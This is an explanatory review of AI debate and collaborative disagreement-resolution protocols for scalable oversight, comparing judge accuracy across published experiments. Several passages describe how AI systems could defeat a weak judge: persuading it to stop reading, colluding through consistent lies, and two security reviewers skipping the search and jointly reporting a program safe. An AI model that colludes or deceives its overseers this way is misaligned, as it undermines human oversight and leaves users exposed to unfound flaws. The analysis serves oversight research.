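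The trader corrects some of the judge's errors. If a judge who hasn't heard about the repair would wrongly call the dam unsafe, the trader earns a reward by mentioning it. But if the judge distrusts all dams and no argument changes that, the predictor does best by forecasting the prejudice, and the trader gains nothing by opposing it. Another commenter pointed out that a trader might even persuade the judge to stop reading, which would make the prediction perfectly stable. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after they had heard every reply.

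Debaters can exploit a prejudiced judge too, but someone else may notice the problem in the debate's transcript. Hubinger's finished predictor gives only the expected verdict. Its developers could compare its predictions with known answers, as both experiments did, but they could not do this for questions that people cannot answer themselves.

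## Experts who work together to settle a disagreement

In the 2018 game, a debater that changes its answer halfway through should lose. In mediation between people, by contrast, the mediator helps both sides find the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends, and settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* adapts this idea to AI systems. In its protocol, disagreement resolution, the speakers still take turns, but they are instructed to look for the right answer and can change their minds.

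### How the protocol works

1. Two AI models, the experts, answer a multiple-choice question independently. They continue only if their answers differ.
2. Each expert reads the other's latest answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each expert keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning in four to six steps, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
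4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the experts agree, up to a limit of five turns.
5. A weaker model, the judge, reads the two final positions. It can confirm or overrule an agreement, and it chooses between the experts if they still disagree.

One question asked for an intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7 and GPT-4o chose 6. After reading each other's reasoning, both switched, so they still disagreed. On the next turn, both switched back. On the third turn, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again and Claude kept that answer, having noticed that GPT-4o's expression, 3 × 7 + 3, left out a seven.

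The experts could swap answers because they revise at the same time. If they had made the same first revisions one after the other and stopped as soon as they agreed, they would have settled on the right answer with GPT-4o going first and the wrong one with Claude going first.

### Accuracy compared with debate

The researchers compared the protocol with three alternatives. In debate, the experts alternated for five rounds, and each had to defend its original answer throughout. In double consultancy, each expert argued for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge read both sides. In the third, the judge answered alone.

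The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level subjects), and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The researchers kept 620 questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right. The table shows the judge's accuracy in percent. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval for the difference from debate excludes zero.

| Experts | Test (questions) | Judge | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
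|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA (126) | GPT-4o mini | 24.6 | 60.9 | 63.9 | 67.5 |
| | | Gemma 3 4B | 26.2 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 65.9* |
| | SuperGPQA (153) | GPT-4o mini | 18.3 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| | | Gemma 3 4B | 14.4 | 61.4 | 52.0 | 64.7* |
| | HLE (88) | GPT-4o mini | 11.4 | 58.0 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| | | Gemma 3 4B | 20.5 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 37.5 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA (101) | GPT-4o mini | 22.8 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 77.2* |
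| | | Gemma 3 4B | 22.8 | 45.2 | 46.8 | 74.3* |
| | SuperGPQA (72) | GPT-4o mini | 18.1 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 66.2* |
| | | Gemma 3 4B | 18.1 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 66.7* |
| | HLE (80) | GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 58.8* |
| | | Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 62.5* |
| Average | | | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the individual accuracies, but with this many questions, chance can shift each accuracy by about 8 to 12 percentage points in either direction.

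The unaided judge is an easy baseline to beat because it has to choose among all the available answers. A judge that knows the experts' two answers, one of which is right, could pick between them at random and be right half the time. Judges averaged 49.2% accuracy with debate, so on average the arguments didn't help them.

A harder baseline is the first answer of the stronger expert in each pair, which was right 64.6% of the time. GLM and Kimi beat this baseline by working together (67.6%, against 64.9% for Kimi's first answers), but GPT-4o and Claude fell below it (56.5%, against 64.4% for Claude's first answers) and also did worse than double consultancy (59.3%). On HLE, Claude's first answer was right 63.6% of the time, but after the two experts conferred, the judges were right only about 38% of the time. GPT-4o switched answers especially often, going from wrong to right in 50% of its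 turns and from right to wrong in 36%.

Because a developer may not know which expert is stronger, the researchers repeated the comparison on samples where each expert had started with the right answer about half the time. Disagreement resolution beat debate in eleven of the twelve comparisons, averaging 58.8% against 42.4%. This is better evidence that the experts corrected each other, since always following the same expert would have given only about 50%.

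### A judge who accepts what the experts agree on

GPT-4o mini judged 619 of these exchanges in the main experiment. The experts reached agreement in 607 of them, and the judge overruled them twice. The judge gave 229 wrong answers in total, and both experts had accepted at least 215 of them. The researchers call such a shared mistake an agreement trap.

The judge therefore did very little judging. Let T be the share of questions on which the experts agree on the right answer, A the share on which they agree on the wrong one, and D the share they leave unresolved. If the judge accepts every agreement and picks the right side of an unresolved dispute with probability q, its accuracy is

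T + qD

In a debate with fixed positions, every dispute stays unresolved, so accuracy is simply q. If q is the same in both protocols, disagreement resolution is more accurate when

T ÷ (T + A) > q

In other words, the experts' agreements have to be right more often than the judge's verdicts. A judge who understands nothing has a q of one half, which is easy to beat. Disagreement resolution's advantage should shrink as the judge improves, and it did when the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair. With the weakest judge on each test, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points. With the two stronger judges, debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

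The paper also proves that experts with well-calibrated confidence will tend to agree on the truth, but this guarantee is too weak to explain the results. Let β be the average squared gap between an expert's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the theorem, both experts end up right at least 1 − 8β of the time. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 75% and "low" as 25%, so β cannot fall below 0.25², or 0.0625, and the guarantee never exceeds 50%. The measured gaps were also much larger when the experts held wrong answers, which suggests that they often stayed confident in their mistakes.

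### What the comparison isolates

The two protocols differ mainly in whether the speakers may change their minds, so the results are not evidence against taking turns. The speaking order also differed slightly, because the debaters alternated while the cooperating experts revised simultaneously, but earlier experiments with prompted models found that this made little difference.

The judges also read different amounts. The debate judge read ten statements of up to 150 words each, while the other judge read two short lists of reasoning steps and a note on whether the experts agreed. A weak judge might do better with less to read, even if no expert changed their mind. Testing debates in which a losing debater could concede would help separate these effects.

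The debate in this experiment was also stricter than the original proposal, in which Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own answers so that no debater had the job of fooling the judge. Here, one expert always had to defend a wrong answer for five rounds. The researchers tested both protocols only with prompts, so they did not measure how training with either would affect a model.

### Why the 2018 proposal kept the contest

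Irving and colleagues considered a cooperative reward, which both debaters would receive whenever both are honest, as a way to make debate safer, since training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They rejected it because the developer has no independent way to recognise honesty. The debaters could collude by telling lies that are consistent with each other, and both would still be rewarded.

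Suppose two AI systems review a program for security flaws, and both earn a reward when the judge accepts their joint report. They can skip the search and report that the program is safe. If one reports a flaw instead, it starts a dispute that it might lose, so it can expect a higher reward for staying quiet. Two copies of the same model can collude this way without secret messages, since they may both decide to skip the search.

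Disagreement resolution relies on experts that generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Its designers acknowledge that it and debate are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. This is plausible when both models already intend to deceive the judge, because debaters can collude too. But the two protocols would create different incentives in training. A debater gets more reward for exposing its opponent's mistake. If developers rewarded experts for agreements that the judge accepts, the experts could get almost the full reward by agreeing on anything, since the judge in this experiment rarely overruled them.

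### Cooperating from opposite sides

A protocol can also encourage cooperation without asking for agreement. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared three ways for two models to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake:

- In competitive debate, each model tries to convince a judge of its assigned answer.
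- In consensus-seeking discussion, the models revise their answers until they agree.
- In collaborative debate, the models defend opposite answers but have to supply evidence the other missed, accept its valid points, and name a possible weakness in their own argument.

The researchers scored the results with F2, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. Across four combinations of debaters and judge, with ten runs each, collaborative debate averaged 81.5, consensus-seeking 79.7 and competitive debate 59.2. Consensus-seeking did worse when one model was much weaker, because the stronger one sometimes gave up a correct answer to agree.

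These scores are less impressive than they look. About 62% of the responses contained a mistake, so a rule that flags every response has a precision P of 0.62 and a recall R of 1. The formula for F2 is

5PR ÷ (4P + R)

which gives about 0.89, or 89 out of 100. None of the three protocols reached this average, so the ranking may partly reflect how readily each one reports a mistake. Competitive debate was at a particular disadvantage, because one debater always had to argue that the response was correct, and its judges missed many mistakes.

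Chen and colleagues also rank the protocols in theory, with collaborative debate first. In their model, each collaborative debater is rewarded for how much information its message adds about the true answer. A developer who does not know the answer cannot calculate that reward, which is the problem Irving and colleagues raised about rewarding honesty. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues gave the debaters instructions instead of rewards, and they leave training to future work. Their ranking also compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibria of the other two protocols, so the comparison itself favours cooperation.

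### Measuring agreement instead of truth

Discussion protocols can also differ in what each speaker sees. In March 2026, Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, tested this with three language models that discussed how world events might affect US inflation. The models gave numerical forecasts in two rounds. The study covered 20 events and repeated each discussion five times under four sets of rules:

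| What each model sees | Turns that respond to another model | Increase in agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier remarks from the same round | 32.0% | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.52) |
| Remarks from the previous round only | 28.2% | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.44) |
| The previous round, with the lowest-ranked model silenced | 25.6% | 0.65 (0.56 to 0.73) |
| Nothing from the others | Not applicable | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |

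The first two rows correspond roughly to alternating and simultaneous turns. A turn counted as a response if it named another model and included a word such as "agree" or "challenge". The difference between 32.0% and 28.2% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The last column shows how much the variance of the forecasts fell between the first and final rounds. A score of 1 means the forecasts became identical. If they moved further apart, the score is 0 rather than negative, so random changes alone produce a positive average. This probably explains why models that saw nothing from each other still scored 0.33. Seeing the others' remarks did not raise agreement significantly above that level.

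Only the version with silencing showed an increase. In that version, a separate model scored the speakers after the first round, and the lowest-ranked one sat out the second. Part of the increase may be automatic, because two forecasts are compared instead of three.

Zargari Marandi did not compare the forecasts with a correct answer, so none of these measures shows whether they were accurate. Three models that converged on the same mistake would get a perfect score for agreement. The study shows that participation rules affect how a group behaves, but not which rules help a judge find the truth.

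Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured accuracy using logic puzzles in which some characters tell the truth and others lie. Groups of models discussed one character at a time and then voted. The strength and diversity of the models mattered most. Letting the models choose the order of discussion or see each other's confidence made little difference. They also found that pressure from the majority discouraged models from correcting mistakes independently. Silencing the lowest-ranked speaker could make this worse if only that speaker has noticed the mistake.
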